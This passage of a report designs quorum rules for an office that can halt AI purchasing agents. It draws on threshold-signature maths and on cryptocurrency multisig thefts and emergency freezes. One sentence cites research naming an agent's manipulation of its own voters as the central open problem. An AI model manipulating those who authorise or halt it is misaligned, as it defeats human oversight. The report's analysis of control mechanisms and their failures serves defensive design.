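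*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a NIST report, warns against assuming that a higher threshold always means more security. If all three of three participants must sign, for example, the key stays secret even if an attacker controls two of them, but any one participant can stop the signing. When k of n participants must sign, the report describes n − k as the ideal number of failures that signing can survive. In some protocols, such as FROST without ROAST, fewer failures can stop it.

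Honest holders may also be unavailable. To tolerate f bad holders and u absent honest ones at the same time, the office needs n − f − u to be at least k. Since k must be at least f + 1, n must be at least 2f + u + 1. Seven holders with a quorum of three can tolerate two bad holders and two absent ones. If the quorum is four, they can tolerate two bad holders and only one absent one.

### When 2f + 1 is not enough

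These limits assume that valid orders don't conflict. Suppose that under a 3-of-7 rule, holders A, B and C sign an order to halt until noon, while D, E and F sign an order to keep running. Both orders are valid, and some agents may halt while others keep running, depending on the sequence in which they receive the orders.

To rule out such conflicts, any two quorums must have at least one honest holder in common, who would refuse to sign both orders. Two groups of k people chosen from n share at least 2k − n members, so 2k − n must be greater than f. The honest holders must still be able to sign alone, so k can't exceed n − f. Combining the two conditions gives

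n ≥ 3f + 1.

With seven holders and a quorum of five, the scheme can tolerate two bad holders. Any two groups of five share at least three people, and at most two of those are bad, so at least one honest holder is in both groups.

This is the usual requirement for Byzantine agreement, in which honest participants must reach the same decision even if others tell different people different things. It applies when message delays are unpredictable. Fewer participants can be enough if every message is signed and certain to arrive by a known deadline, but an office shouldn't count on punctual messages during an emergency.

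The office can avoid the problem for halts and restarts by numbering each halt. An agent stops when it receives any valid halt, and a restart order lists the halts it lifts. If a restart for halt 12 and a new halt 13 are issued at about the same time, every agent ends up stopped, whichever order it receives first. The holders don't need to agree on a sequence, so 2f + 1 of them are enough. The office still needs the larger number for decisions where only one of two rival orders can stand, such as who replaces a retiring holder.

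### When holders fail together

So far an attacker has had to win over each holder separately. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that captures all seven at once, such as a malicious update to the signing program they all use. The chance of capture becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × (the chance from the formula).

| Signatures required | Capture, independent holders | Capture, with a 1% common cause |
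|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |
| 7 | Less than 0.000001% | 1.0% |

The common cause keeps the chance of capture at 1% or higher, whatever the value of k. Without it, raising k from three to five made capture 600 times less likely. With it, the same change removes only about a quarter of the risk and still raises the daytime chance of paralysis to 15%. Beyond a certain point, paying for a second, independently written signing program does more good than requiring another signature.

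The risk of paralysis also has a lower limit. If all the holders receive alarms through one messaging service, and that service is down 1% of the time, the office will miss at least 1% of its halts even if a single signature is enough.

A cause that affects only some of the holders is easier to deal with. Suppose four of the seven use the same model of phone, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a way into all four. The attacker then has at least a 1% chance of capturing a quorum of three or four. With a quorum of five, the attacker must also compromise another holder, which lowers the risk to 0.14%. The office should avoid letting k holders share any one weakness and, to protect against outages, avoid letting n − k + 1 holders depend on the same service.

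Honest holders can also make the same mistake together. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* excludes from its formula validators who rely on a shared source and honest validators who have been deceived. If all seven holders watch the same dashboard, one false reading could lead them all to sign a wrongful halt in good faith. To catch such an error, some holders would need their own way of checking what the agents are doing.

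### Weighted votes

The office could give some holders more votes than others. With threshold signatures, the simplest way is to give those holders several shares each. Suppose one of the seven holders has three votes, the other six have one each, and an order needs four votes. The chance of capture is then 1.3%, and the daytime chance of paralysis is 2.0%. Both chances are lower under a plain 3-of-7 rule, at 0.38% and 0.47%.

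The extra votes make things worse because an attacker who controls the person who has them needs only one more holder, and if that person is asleep, four of the other six must respond. Extra weight makes sense only for a holder who is much harder to corrupt and much easier to reach than the rest.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way to weight the choices of a larger public. People who benefit or suffer from an AI agent spend a special currency to support running or stopping it. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who spend 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who spends 36 has a strength of 36. The agent may run even though the objector spent more than all the supporters together.

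This rule favours broad support over wealth, but it depends on knowing which accounts belong to separate people. If the objector could open four false accounts and spend 9 units from each, the opposition's strength would be (4 × 3)² = 144, and the agent would stop. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system verifies people's identities. They also exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from the scope of their design and call an agent's manipulation of its own voters the central open problem.

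### Quorums made of groups

A rule can also specify where the signatures must come from. Suppose nine holders are split into three groups of three, each group has a different employer, and every holder has the same 5% and 80% probabilities as before. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing each group all at once, for example by taking over the employer's computers.

| Rule for nine holders | Capture, independent holders | Capture, with the 1% risk to each group | Paralysis | Fewest holders who can block |
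|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any six | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 8.6% | 4 |
| Two from each group | 0.00004% | 0.0005% | 28% | 2 |
| Two from any one group | 2.2% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 6 |

If the holders are independent, requiring two from each group gains little over requiring any six. If an attacker can compromise whole groups at once, the two-per-group rule makes capture about 70 times less likely, because an attacker with two complete groups still can't sign. However, the rule also more than triples the chance of paralysis and lets two people in the same group block every order.

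That makes "two from each group" a reasonable rule for restarts but a poor one for halts. For a halt, the office could instead accept two signatures from any one group. This rule would miss about one daytime halt in 900, but an attacker could cause a wrongful halt by winning over just one group.

With a multisignature, the agents can enforce such rules by checking which group each signer belongs to. Brandão and colleagues give the example of an order that needs one signature from each of three groups with different roles. With a threshold signature, the office can split the private key into three numbers that add up to it, then share each number among one group's members so that any two of them can use that number. The "any one group" rule would need a separate halt key, with a full set of shares for each group.

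The DNS ceremony is a grouped quorum too, since it needs three of the seven officers and one person from each of four pairs of staff. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) also bars anyone from holding the combinations to both kinds of safe. If each person had only an 80% chance of being available, there would be too few officers 0.5% of the time, but the ceremony as a whole would fail about 15% of the time. Most of the risk would come from the staff, because each role has only one spare person.

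### Two to pause, five to prolong

The joint office can set different thresholds for starting and prolonging a halt. For example, any two of the seven holders could stop the agents for one hour, but five would have to agree to prolong the halt. An attacker would then have a 4.4% chance of being able to cause a wrongful pause and a 0.0006% chance of being able to prolong it.

At night, if each holder has a 40% chance of responding within ten minutes, the office would fail to start a needed halt 16% of the time. A single 3-of-7 rule would fail 42% of the time, and a 5-of-7 rule 90%. The pause then gives the office an hour to wake the others. If it has a 90% chance of reaching each holder in that time, it will fail to gather five signatures 2.6% of the time. The chance of failure over both stages is about 18%, or slightly less because the first signers are already awake.

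The office would need to stop two dishonest holders from renewing the pause every hour. It could ban further pauses for a week after one expires, but then an attacker could trigger a false alarm just before a real emergency and leave the office unable to act. A better rule would limit each holder to one unconfirmed pause a month. Two dishonest holders could then pause the network for an hour, and the other five could still pause it again.

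Blocking the pause takes six holders, but blocking its extension in the second stage takes only three. An attacker would have a 0.38% chance of blocking the extension, and the faulty agents would then start buying again when the hour ended. The office could instead keep the agents stopped until five holders agree to restart them, but three dishonest holders could then begin a wrongful halt and prevent the others from ending it.

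Chandra and colleagues also put the burden on those who want the agent to run. Its authorisation must be renewed every period, and support must exceed opposition by a larger margin to start the agent than to keep it running. Suppose the required margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue. In their example, support of 100 against opposition of 36 leaves a margin of 64, so the agent starts. If a second objector spends 4 units, opposition rises to 64 and the margin falls to 36, which is enough to keep a running agent going but not to start a stopped one. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the agent from switching on and off whenever a few people change their minds.

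For the purchasing network, the better default depends on how long the firms can manage without their agents. If a hospital can order gloves by telephone for a day or two, keeping the agents stopped is safer, as long as the office can reach five honest holders before supplies run out.

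## How real quorums have been captured or lost

The best-documented quorum failures come from cryptocurrency, where multisignatures protect large sums and anyone can see a theft on the blockchain, the public record of all transactions. In four cases between 2022 and 2026, attackers obtained enough signatures to take what the quorum protected. In a fifth case, an election in 2025, one lost key made the votes unreadable without any attacker being involved.

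| Case | Signatures or shares required | What failed | When someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin bridge, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company's security, plus one old permission | After six days |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | Several computers, through one infected file | Within 17 seconds of the theft |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | One website | The same day |
| Drift Protocol, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two signers' judgement | The same day |
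| Cryptologists' election, 2025 | 3 of 3 | One trustee's key storage | At the count |

### Ronin: five keys and one break-in

The Ronin bridge let players of the game Axie Infinity move money between Ethereum, a large blockchain, and Ronin, a smaller one run by the game's developer, Sky Mavis. Nine computers called validators each held their own key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, so it could not approve a withdrawal alone.

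Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the network lost that protection. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a rush of users and asked Axie DAO, which ran another of the validators, for help. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still collect five signatures.

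According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to reach the validators. On March 23, 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

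If nine separate holders each had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing five of them would be about one in 30,000. But with the old permission in place, a break-in at Sky Mavis was enough to capture the quorum. If Sky Mavis had the same 5% chance of being compromised, the risk was at least one in 20.

Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine when it announced the theft, and replaced its own validators two days later. The bridge stayed closed for about three months. Ronin blamed the small number of validators, and the company planned to have more than 100 eventually. That would help only if different organisations ran them, since an intruder who controls a company's systems can use 40 of its keys as easily as four. Sky Mavis had originally set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the network. Under an eight-of-nine rule, any two validators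 can block a withdrawal, and a halt office with the same rule would often be unable to halt an agent.

### Radiant: a pause that came in time and failed

Radiant Capital, a lending platform, looked better prepared. Its quorum was three of 11 signers, according to Protos' *Radiant Capital’s $50M crypto hack underlines DeFi’s multisig dependence*. The Record reported that the three signers whom the attackers compromised lived in different places and kept their keys on hardware wallets, small devices that sign without revealing the key. OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* quotes a developer who understood that these signers also used different operating systems, programs and wallets, and had simulated every transaction before signing it.

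A single infected file got past all of these safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, a developer received a document that seemed to come from a former contractor and sent it to colleagues for comment, infecting several of their computers. The malware then showed signers the transactions they expected while sending different ones to their hardware wallets. The attackers collected the signatures they needed over several attempts.

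On October 16, 2024 they used them. Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* gives the sequence:

- At 17:09:18 UTC, the attackers took over Radiant's lending program on Arbitrum, one of several blockchains it used, and emptied it.
- At 17:09:35, an automatic system paused the lending program on Ethereum.
- At 17:09:40, it paused the one on BNB Chain, which held about three times as much money.
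- Eighty seconds later, the attackers took about $18 million from BNB Chain anyway.
- Four hours and 27 minutes after the first theft, Radiant removed the compromised signers from its multisignatures.

The pause stopped customers from using the lending program, but its owners could still replace it. The attackers could sign as the owners, so they replaced the paused program with their own. Hacken argues that the automatic system should have removed the compromised signers instead of pausing the program. Hacken sells a product that does this, but the timeline supports its argument. For the 300 firms, the equivalent would be a thief who cannot sign a restart but can send the purchasing agents a software update that makes them ignore halts.

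Radiant then changed its rule to four of seven, CryptoSlate reported. If each holder independently has a 5% risk of being compromised, that cuts the chance of capture from 1.5% to 0.02%. The change helps much less when colleagues pass around an infected file. Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem* lists two other useful changes: a 72-hour wait before any change to the lending program's settings takes effect, and a separate emergency multisignature for pausing. These came too late to save the business, which lost over $50 million and began winding down in June 2026, according to Coin360.

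### Bybit: three signers and one website

Four months after the Radiant theft, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve any transfer from the wallet involved. They all used the website of Safe, a company whose multisignature wallets Radiant had also used.

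The attackers broke into the computer of a Safe developer and altered the website's code. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* dates the change to February 19, 2025, two days before the theft. The altered code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet or one other account, so Safe's other customers had no problem to report. Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but they were approving the replacement of the wallet's program with one that the attackers controlled.

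All three signatures were genuine, and each signer could have refused. But the signers all got their information from the same source, so their three approvals amounted to one check. Bybit reported the theft the same day. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) faults Bybit for having no independent way to verify a transaction before approval and no live monitoring of its signing process.

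Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who says the signers approved the fraudulent transaction without verifying its full details on their hardware devices. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a device could have displayed and found long strings of code that differed only slightly from those of a normal transfer. The clearest warning was a single field for the type of operation, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. A very careful signer might have stopped, but no one should have relied on that check.

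Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reports that Safe hired the security firm Mandiant and tightened its systems. Its server now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature belongs to a different transaction. In the Radiant case, by contrast, Safe had denied that anyone had tampered with its website and blamed the loss on people signing what they could not read.

### Drift: approvals that never expired

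Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million in an attack on April 1, 2026, which it confirmed that day. In a statement that Garcia (2026) and Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quote, Drift said that an attacker had rapidly taken over its Security Council's administrative powers. According to QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026), any two of the council's five members could act, and the attacker emptied the exchange in under 12 minutes.

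The attack relied on a Solana feature called a durable nonce, which is unrelated to the secret nonces in FROST. An ordinary Solana transaction soon expires if nobody submits it, but one with a durable nonce stays valid until someone does. OtterSec (2025) had warned more than a year earlier that if signers cannot see what they are signing, an attacker can save their approvals for later.

The preparations took at least nine days. Four Pillars reports that on March 23 the attacker set up durable nonces for two of the council's signers. On March 27 the council moved to a new multisignature, which should have made any stored approvals useless. But replacing keys does not stop an attacker who can get approvals from the people holding them, and this attacker obtained approvals from signers of the new multisignature.

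The takeover is more certain than how the attacker persuaded the signers. QuillAudits says two people were deceived, but the day after the theft, Bloomberg called such a deception speculation, and BlockSec wrote its analysis before Drift had published a full account.

The joint office would be open to the same trick. Someone could persuade three holders to sign a restart order, supposedly for a drill, and save it for a real halt. Numbering the halts would not fully prevent this, because an attacker could guess the next number. The agents would also have to reject orders that are too old.

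### A lost key and a second election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. For the 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. IACR (2025) says the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

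One trustee permanently lost his part of the key, which the association called an honest mistake. Nobody could decrypt the result without that part, so the association voided the election and held another from November 21 to December 20, with the same candidates and a replacement trustee. Helios encrypts votes with a public key and needs the trustees' private keys only at the end, so the loss of a private key can go unnoticed until the count.

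The association moved to a 2-of-3 quorum and promised the trustees a written procedure. Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their key and a 1% chance of being corrupt. If all three must take part, there is a 3% chance that the count fails and a one-in-a-million chance that the trustees conspire to break ballot secrecy. If any two are enough, both chances are 0.03%. The change makes losing an election a hundred times less likely but weakens the guarantee of secrecy, which still looks adequate for a learned society.

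### Separate keys, shared weaknesses

Nobody broke a signature scheme in any of the four thefts. Trail of Bits argues in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that skilled attackers increasingly exploit weaknesses in how organisations operate rather than technical flaws. Hacken counted 67 incidents and $764 million of losses in the second quarter of 2026 and attributed 88% to operational failures.

At Ronin, one company controlled four of the keys. At Radiant, the signers trusted files they received from one another, and at Bybit they all relied on the same website. In all three cases, the attackers needed far fewer separate compromises than the quorum size suggested. The earlier calculation with a 1% common cause illustrates this danger.

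Drift fits less well. The attacker needed two signers and apparently deceived two. The same story may have worked on both, but no public evidence shows whether it did. If the deceptions were separate, the signers were as independent as they were supposed to be, and a threshold of two was too low for signers who could be deceived.

### Showing signers what they sign

An independent display is the obvious remedy for what happened at Radiant and Bybit. Each signer reads the order on a device that decodes the exact data about to be signed, without relying on the website that proposed it. European payment rules similarly require the code that authorises a payment to be specific to the amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes extending this to cryptocurrency by having several independent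 signers decode each transaction and check its effects.

There is some evidence that clearer displays help. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) found in a user study that plain explanations of transactions made people more accurate and more confident, with less mental effort. But confidence is useful only if the explanation is true, and malware had written the clear, reassuring information that Radiant's signers saw on their screens.

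Rivas and colleagues think that hardware wallets with readable displays can protect signers even when their laptops are infected. They also argue that Bybit's transactions were hard to read because its wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. This problem should be easier for the 300 firms to avoid, because a halt order can be one short sentence, such as "stop all agents until noon on Friday". The office could allow only a few fixed kinds of order, and handle changes to the list of holders or to the agents' software through a separate, slower procedure.

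None of this protects a holder who reads the order correctly and has been misled about the reason for it.

### Varied equipment and employers

Radiant is the best available test of using varied hardware and software, and the result is discouraging. If the developer quoted by OneKey was right, the signers had varied their equipment as experts recommend. The attack still reached them through a file they all opened and a website they all used.

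Varied equipment may still help. At Bybit, a signer who had read the transaction in another supplier's program might have seen that it was not a transfer. The published cases include no theft that varied equipment stopped, but such a success would rarely make the news. The joint office should first vary whatever all holders rely on to learn what an order contains.

There is a stronger case for choosing keyholders from different employers. If nine unconnected organisations had run Ronin's validators, with no permission to sign for one another, the break-in at Sky Mavis would have given the attackers only one signature. The office would have to keep checking that the keyholders remained independent, since Ronin's fifth key was independent until its holder allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf.

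### Delays, and someone to watch

A delay between approval and effect gives honest people time to cancel an order. Drift's council had no such delay, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature*. The 72-hour delay Radiant has since adopted would probably have saved most of its money in the 2024 attack. The alarm went off within seconds, and the company removed the compromised signers that evening. With the delay, the attackers' new program could not have taken effect until days later.

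The same three-day delay would not have stopped the Ronin theft by itself, because nobody noticed the theft for six days. A delay helps only if someone is alerted to the pending order and someone outside the captured quorum can cancel it.

Delays also suit only some orders. The joint office could delay restarts by perhaps a few hours, and software updates and changes of holders by perhaps several days, but delaying a halt would defeat its purpose.

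### Testing that the shares still exist

Regular tests guard against losses like the cryptologists'. Each holder signs a harmless message, and anyone who can't gets a new share while enough of the other shares still work. Every year, the DNS root's operators ask the holders of their backup shares to prove they still have them.

Suppose any five of seven shares can recover a key, and each holder has a 2% chance of losing their share each year. If nobody checks for five years, there is a 2.3% chance that too few shares are left to recover the key. If the office tests the shares every year and replaces any that are missing, the chance of running short at any point in those five years falls to about 0.13%. These inputs are invented, since nobody publishes how often holders lose shares.

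A test before the 2025 election would have helped only if the key had already been lost. Such a test also cannot detect theft, because a holder whose share has been copied can still sign.

### Why there is no failure rate

The published cases can't show what fraction of quorums fail each year, because nobody has counted the quorums that never failed. Five failures would be alarming among 100 quorums but a fine record among 100,000.

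Larger collections have the same gap. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) analyses 705 known attacks on blockchain systems. Its data can show how losses vary between attacks, but they don't include multisignatures that nobody has robbed.

The failures that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Anyone can see a theft from a blockchain, but a company that catches a bribed signer may not disclose it. People hear about a lost key mainly when there was no spare. If the cryptologists had used a 2-of-3 quorum from the beginning, they would have counted the votes without the missing key, and few people would have heard about it.

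Even a reliable rate of capture for cryptocurrency wallets would be hard to apply to the joint office, because thieves attack wallets for money they can keep. A supplier who wants the purchasing agents to go on buying, or a government that wants them to stop, has other motives and perhaps better means. The office can use unannounced drills to measure how quickly its holders respond, but it has no comparable way to measure how often someone will try to capture them.

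## Emergency councils: how fast they halt, and under what rules

It is easier to study how quickly keyholders stop a system in an emergency than how often attackers capture them. Most of the evidence comes from blockchains. Many blockchain programs hold large sums, run day and night, and can be stopped by a small group. The blockchain records when the group acted, to the minute. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 standard designs, including a "network freezer" that suspends all activity until people have repaired the system.

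### How much stops, and who decides

Elem and Talmon classify these interventions by how much of the system stops (scope) and who may order them (authority). They distinguish five scopes.

| Scope | On a blockchain | For the purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network | All transactions stop | Every firm's agents stop |
| Asset | Nobody can move one currency | Agents stop buying one product |
| Protocol | One lending program stops | All agents running one company's software stop |
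| Module | The program stops forced sales but still accepts repayments | Agents stop placing orders but still pay for goods received |
| Account | One address can't send money | One agent stops |

A root halt applies to the whole network. Narrower halts affect fewer uninvolved parties, but someone first has to work out which account or function is at fault.

The authority to halt may belong to a fixed set of signers, a council with a written mandate, or users or operators who vote. A fixed set of signers and a council can use the same multisignature, but the council's mandate usually limits when it may act and requires it to explain itself afterwards. The software might not enforce those limits.

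### What the power to halt costs

Elem and Talmon compare designs by their expected cost:

cost = C + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B).

C is the burden that giving anyone this power places on users, who have to trust the holders even if nobody ever orders a halt. For each kind of emergency h, Pr(h) is its probability and D(h) is the damage it does per hour. T is the time the design takes to contain the emergency, and B is the disruption the halt itself causes.

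Suppose the joint office has a 50% chance of facing one emergency this year, which would cost the firms $2 million an hour, and any halt would cause $1 million of disruption. The firms put the standing cost at $2 million for a fixed set of signers, $500,000 for a council and $100,000 for a vote of all 300 firms. If these take 30 minutes, 75 minutes and three days to act, the expected costs are $3 million, $2.25 million and $72.6 million, so the council is the cheapest. If the damage exceeded $4 million an hour, the fixed signers would be cheaper than the council, because the expected saving from acting 45 minutes sooner would exceed the extra $1.5 million the firms assign to the trust they require.

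The formula fits a halt office imperfectly. It treats disruption as a fixed harm, however long the halt lasts, on the reasoning that a three-hour pause is not three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. That may be true of a trading program, but a hospital that can manage without its purchasing agents for an afternoon may not manage for a week. The formula also has no separate term for a malicious halt, which can happen when there is no emergency, so C has to include that risk.

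C is also hard to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate it from a project's market value and adjust it for users' attitudes, which a program scored from the wording of online posts. The 271 posts averaged +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is nearly neutral. Elem and Talmon advise using C and B as aids to thinking, since designers can't measure either with much confidence.

### Thirty minutes, an hour or several weeks

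Of the 705 attacks in Elem and Talmon's collection, 601 were technical exploits that an emergency mechanism could in principle have limited. Someone used such a mechanism in 130 of them, or 22%. These 130 cases account for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion in losses, so interventions are concentrated in the larger attacks. The other 471 cases don't show how often holders failed to act, because many of those projects may have had no emergency mechanism.

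Fewer than 50 attacks caused about 80% of the losses. A halt mechanism therefore provides most of its value in a few very large emergencies, and its holders may wait years for one.

Elem and Talmon selected 52 interventions for which they could verify the timing, the authority and the result.

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signers | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
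| Council | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The order of the times is plausible, since a larger group takes longer to assemble and persuade, but the exact figures are less reliable. When Elem and Talmon sort the cases by scope instead, the median is 90 minutes for accounts and modules and 114 minutes for whole protocols and networks. Those medians are hard to reconcile with 30 minutes for the fixed signers, who handled nearly three quarters of the cases. The times are also measured from when someone notices the attack, so they leave out delays like the six days at Ronin.

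Even 30 minutes is too slow for some attacks. The thief emptied Drift in under 12 minutes. In October 2026, thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of the exchange Binance in about 20 minutes, according to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026).

The success rates do not show that votes contain attacks better. The 87.8% is the average of only five scores: 100, 73, 100, 66 and 100. One more vote that failed completely would have lowered it to 73%. Also, in most of the five cases, someone else had already stopped the thief, and the vote decided what to do next. In December 2025, for example, the Gnosis Chain network recovered $9.4 million through a change its community had approved. That took about 30 days, but an earlier freeze had kept the money in place. Elem and Talmon say that success in this group is closer to recovery than to containment.

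There is also a selection effect, since a project is more likely to hold a vote if it still has something left to save. Euler, a lending platform without an emergency override, lost $197 million in March 2023 and had to negotiate with the attacker to get the money back.

The gap between councils and fixed signers is also weak evidence, because there are only nine council cases and the fixed signers may have faced the attacks in which most of the money was gone before anyone could act.

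Halts of single accounts or modules had an average success of 43.5%, against 40.4% for halts of whole protocols or networks. The difference is too small to prove that narrow halts work better, but it gives no sign that they work worse. The joint office should therefore be able to stop one agent or one kind of order, not only the whole network.

### Stopping a whole network: BNB Chain

The closest precedent for a root halt is BNB Chain's response in October 2022, when an attacker carried out a $570 million exploit of the bridge connecting it to other blockchains. BNB Chain's validators, who run the computers that add new transactions, agreed to stop adding any. The network also blocked the attacker's addresses with a list in its configuration.

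The halt reduced further losses, but it also stopped payments and trades by people who had nothing to do with the bridge. According to Elem and Talmon, it left the impression that a small group could stop the network at its own discretion. Both complaints would apply to the joint office, which could stop a hospital's working agents because of a fault in another firm's agents.

The joint office could shorten the disruption by stopping all the agents first and releasing the unaffected ones as soon as it knew which were faulty. The Flow network did something similar in December 2025, after an attacker created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. The validators halted the whole network, but the recovery restricted only 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000. A council then destroyed the counterfeits.

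### Freezing two addresses: Sui

In May 2025, a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Sui's validators refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million while other users kept transacting. Cetus then called for a vote on changing the network's software to recover the money. Votes counted in proportion to stake, the money that people commit to the network's validators, and 90.9% of the stake was in favour. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The recovered money went into a wallet that required four of six signatures to spend from.

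Elem and Talmon count this as a vote with a 73% success rate. But the validators had frozen $162 million of the $220 million, or 73.6%, before anyone voted, so the rate appears to reflect that earlier freeze.

The freeze harmed hardly any bystanders, so the criticism concerned the power it had revealed. The exchange Bybit scanned 166 networks and found 16 with active freezing functions and 19 more that could add them with minor changes. It cited Sui's freeze as an example of a list that operators can change while the network is running. Elem and Talmon describe the wider objection that people demand such powers during a crisis and see them as a back door afterwards.

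VeChain, one of the networks on Bybit's list, disputed Bybit's description of its "hidden freezing capabilities". VeChain said its validators enforce a blocklist that its community authorised by vote in 2019, and that no administrator can use it alone. A blocked user may see no difference between this and a freeze controlled by one administrator, but abusing the blocklist would take many more people.

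Narrow freezes can also fail. In November 2025, the Sonic network froze an attacker's account within two hours, but 78.5% of the money still got away because the attacker had signed permissions that let a second, unfrozen address move it. Similarly, if a purchasing agent were halted, a freight agent it had engaged could keep acting on permissions the purchasing agent had issued, unless the halt also cancelled them.

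### Arbitrum's two freezes

Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council. Any nine members can change the blockchain's core programs immediately. In April 2026, a thief stole $292 million from the project Kelp DAO and moved part of it to Arbitrum. Late on April 20, the council froze 30,766 ether there, worth about $71 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

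According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council altered a program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, so that the council could send a transaction in the thief's name. The transaction moved the money to a holding address, and the council restored the original program in the same step. Arbitrum announced that only a governance vote by token holders could release the money.

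The theft happened over a weekend and the freeze came late on Monday, about a day or more later. The council was faster in October. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) puts the start of the Binance theft at 20:05 UTC on October 29. The council froze some of the stolen money four hours later, at 00:08 UTC, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026).

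The council moved more slowly when no money was at risk. In May, it took about 66 hours to review and fix a flaw in Arbitrum's voting system (Arbitrum, *Security Council Emergency Action*, May 24, 2026).

All three responses took longer than the 60 to 90 minutes in Elem and Talmon's sample, though the times for the two thefts include the delay before anyone raised the alarm. The council's quorum of nine and its method may also slow it down. For the April freeze, Arbitrum's contributors had to prepare a special transaction and the council had to verify it. A halt office could save that time by preparing and testing its orders in advance.

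Releasing the money takes much longer than freezing it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that token holders backed releasing the Kelp money with 91% support in a preliminary vote in May. The binding vote and several waiting periods would take another 35 days, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order*.

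The binding vote on the Binance money was due to close on December 4, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The money could therefore be released on December 22 at the earliest, 53 days after a freeze that had taken four hours. The vote also came close to failing because of low turnout. Two days before it closed, holders had cast 160.6 million tokens in favour, only 7% above the required 150 million.

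A slow release does little harm when a freeze affects one thief's address. But if the joint office wrongly halted 300 firms and needed 53 days to restart them, the halt would probably do more harm than most faults. The broader a halt is, the faster the key holders must be able to lift it, even if lifting it requires more signatures.

### What the critics wanted

Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the April freeze, but several asked for limits. One noted that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address, and asked what would stop it from doing so for other purposes. Others wanted published criteria for emergency action, a statement of who may request it, and a report after each use.

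These requests expose a weakness in the rule that only a vote can release the money. The nine signers who moved it to the holding address could alter the program again and move it out, so the rule depends on their restraint. The firms could enforce a similar rule better if restarting their agents required a different key and the people who can halt the agents had no control over the agents' software. Radiant's attackers defeated a pause because they had that control over Radiant's software.

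Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the total for the October freezes at about $3 billion. About $2.4 billion of this was in currencies issued by Tether and Circle, which can freeze their own currencies on anyone's account. *Masks Off* (Torpey, 2026) responded to the freezes with a broader complaint, that much of the industry's supposed decentralisation is "more theater than technical reality". The 300 firms could avoid that complaint by stating the office's powers openly in the contract they sign, but they would still need criteria for using those powers.

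### One signature to stop

Liqwid, a lending platform, uses two emergency switches. One lets a single member of its core team stop the platform's markets from processing transactions if the price data fails. Liqwid estimated in a March 2024 proposal that this would take 5 to 15 minutes. The other switch belongs to a group called the Pause Guardian and requires four signatures. Requiring only one signature saves time when the platform is losing money quickly, and the Pause Guardian is a backup if the core team is unavailable or compromised.

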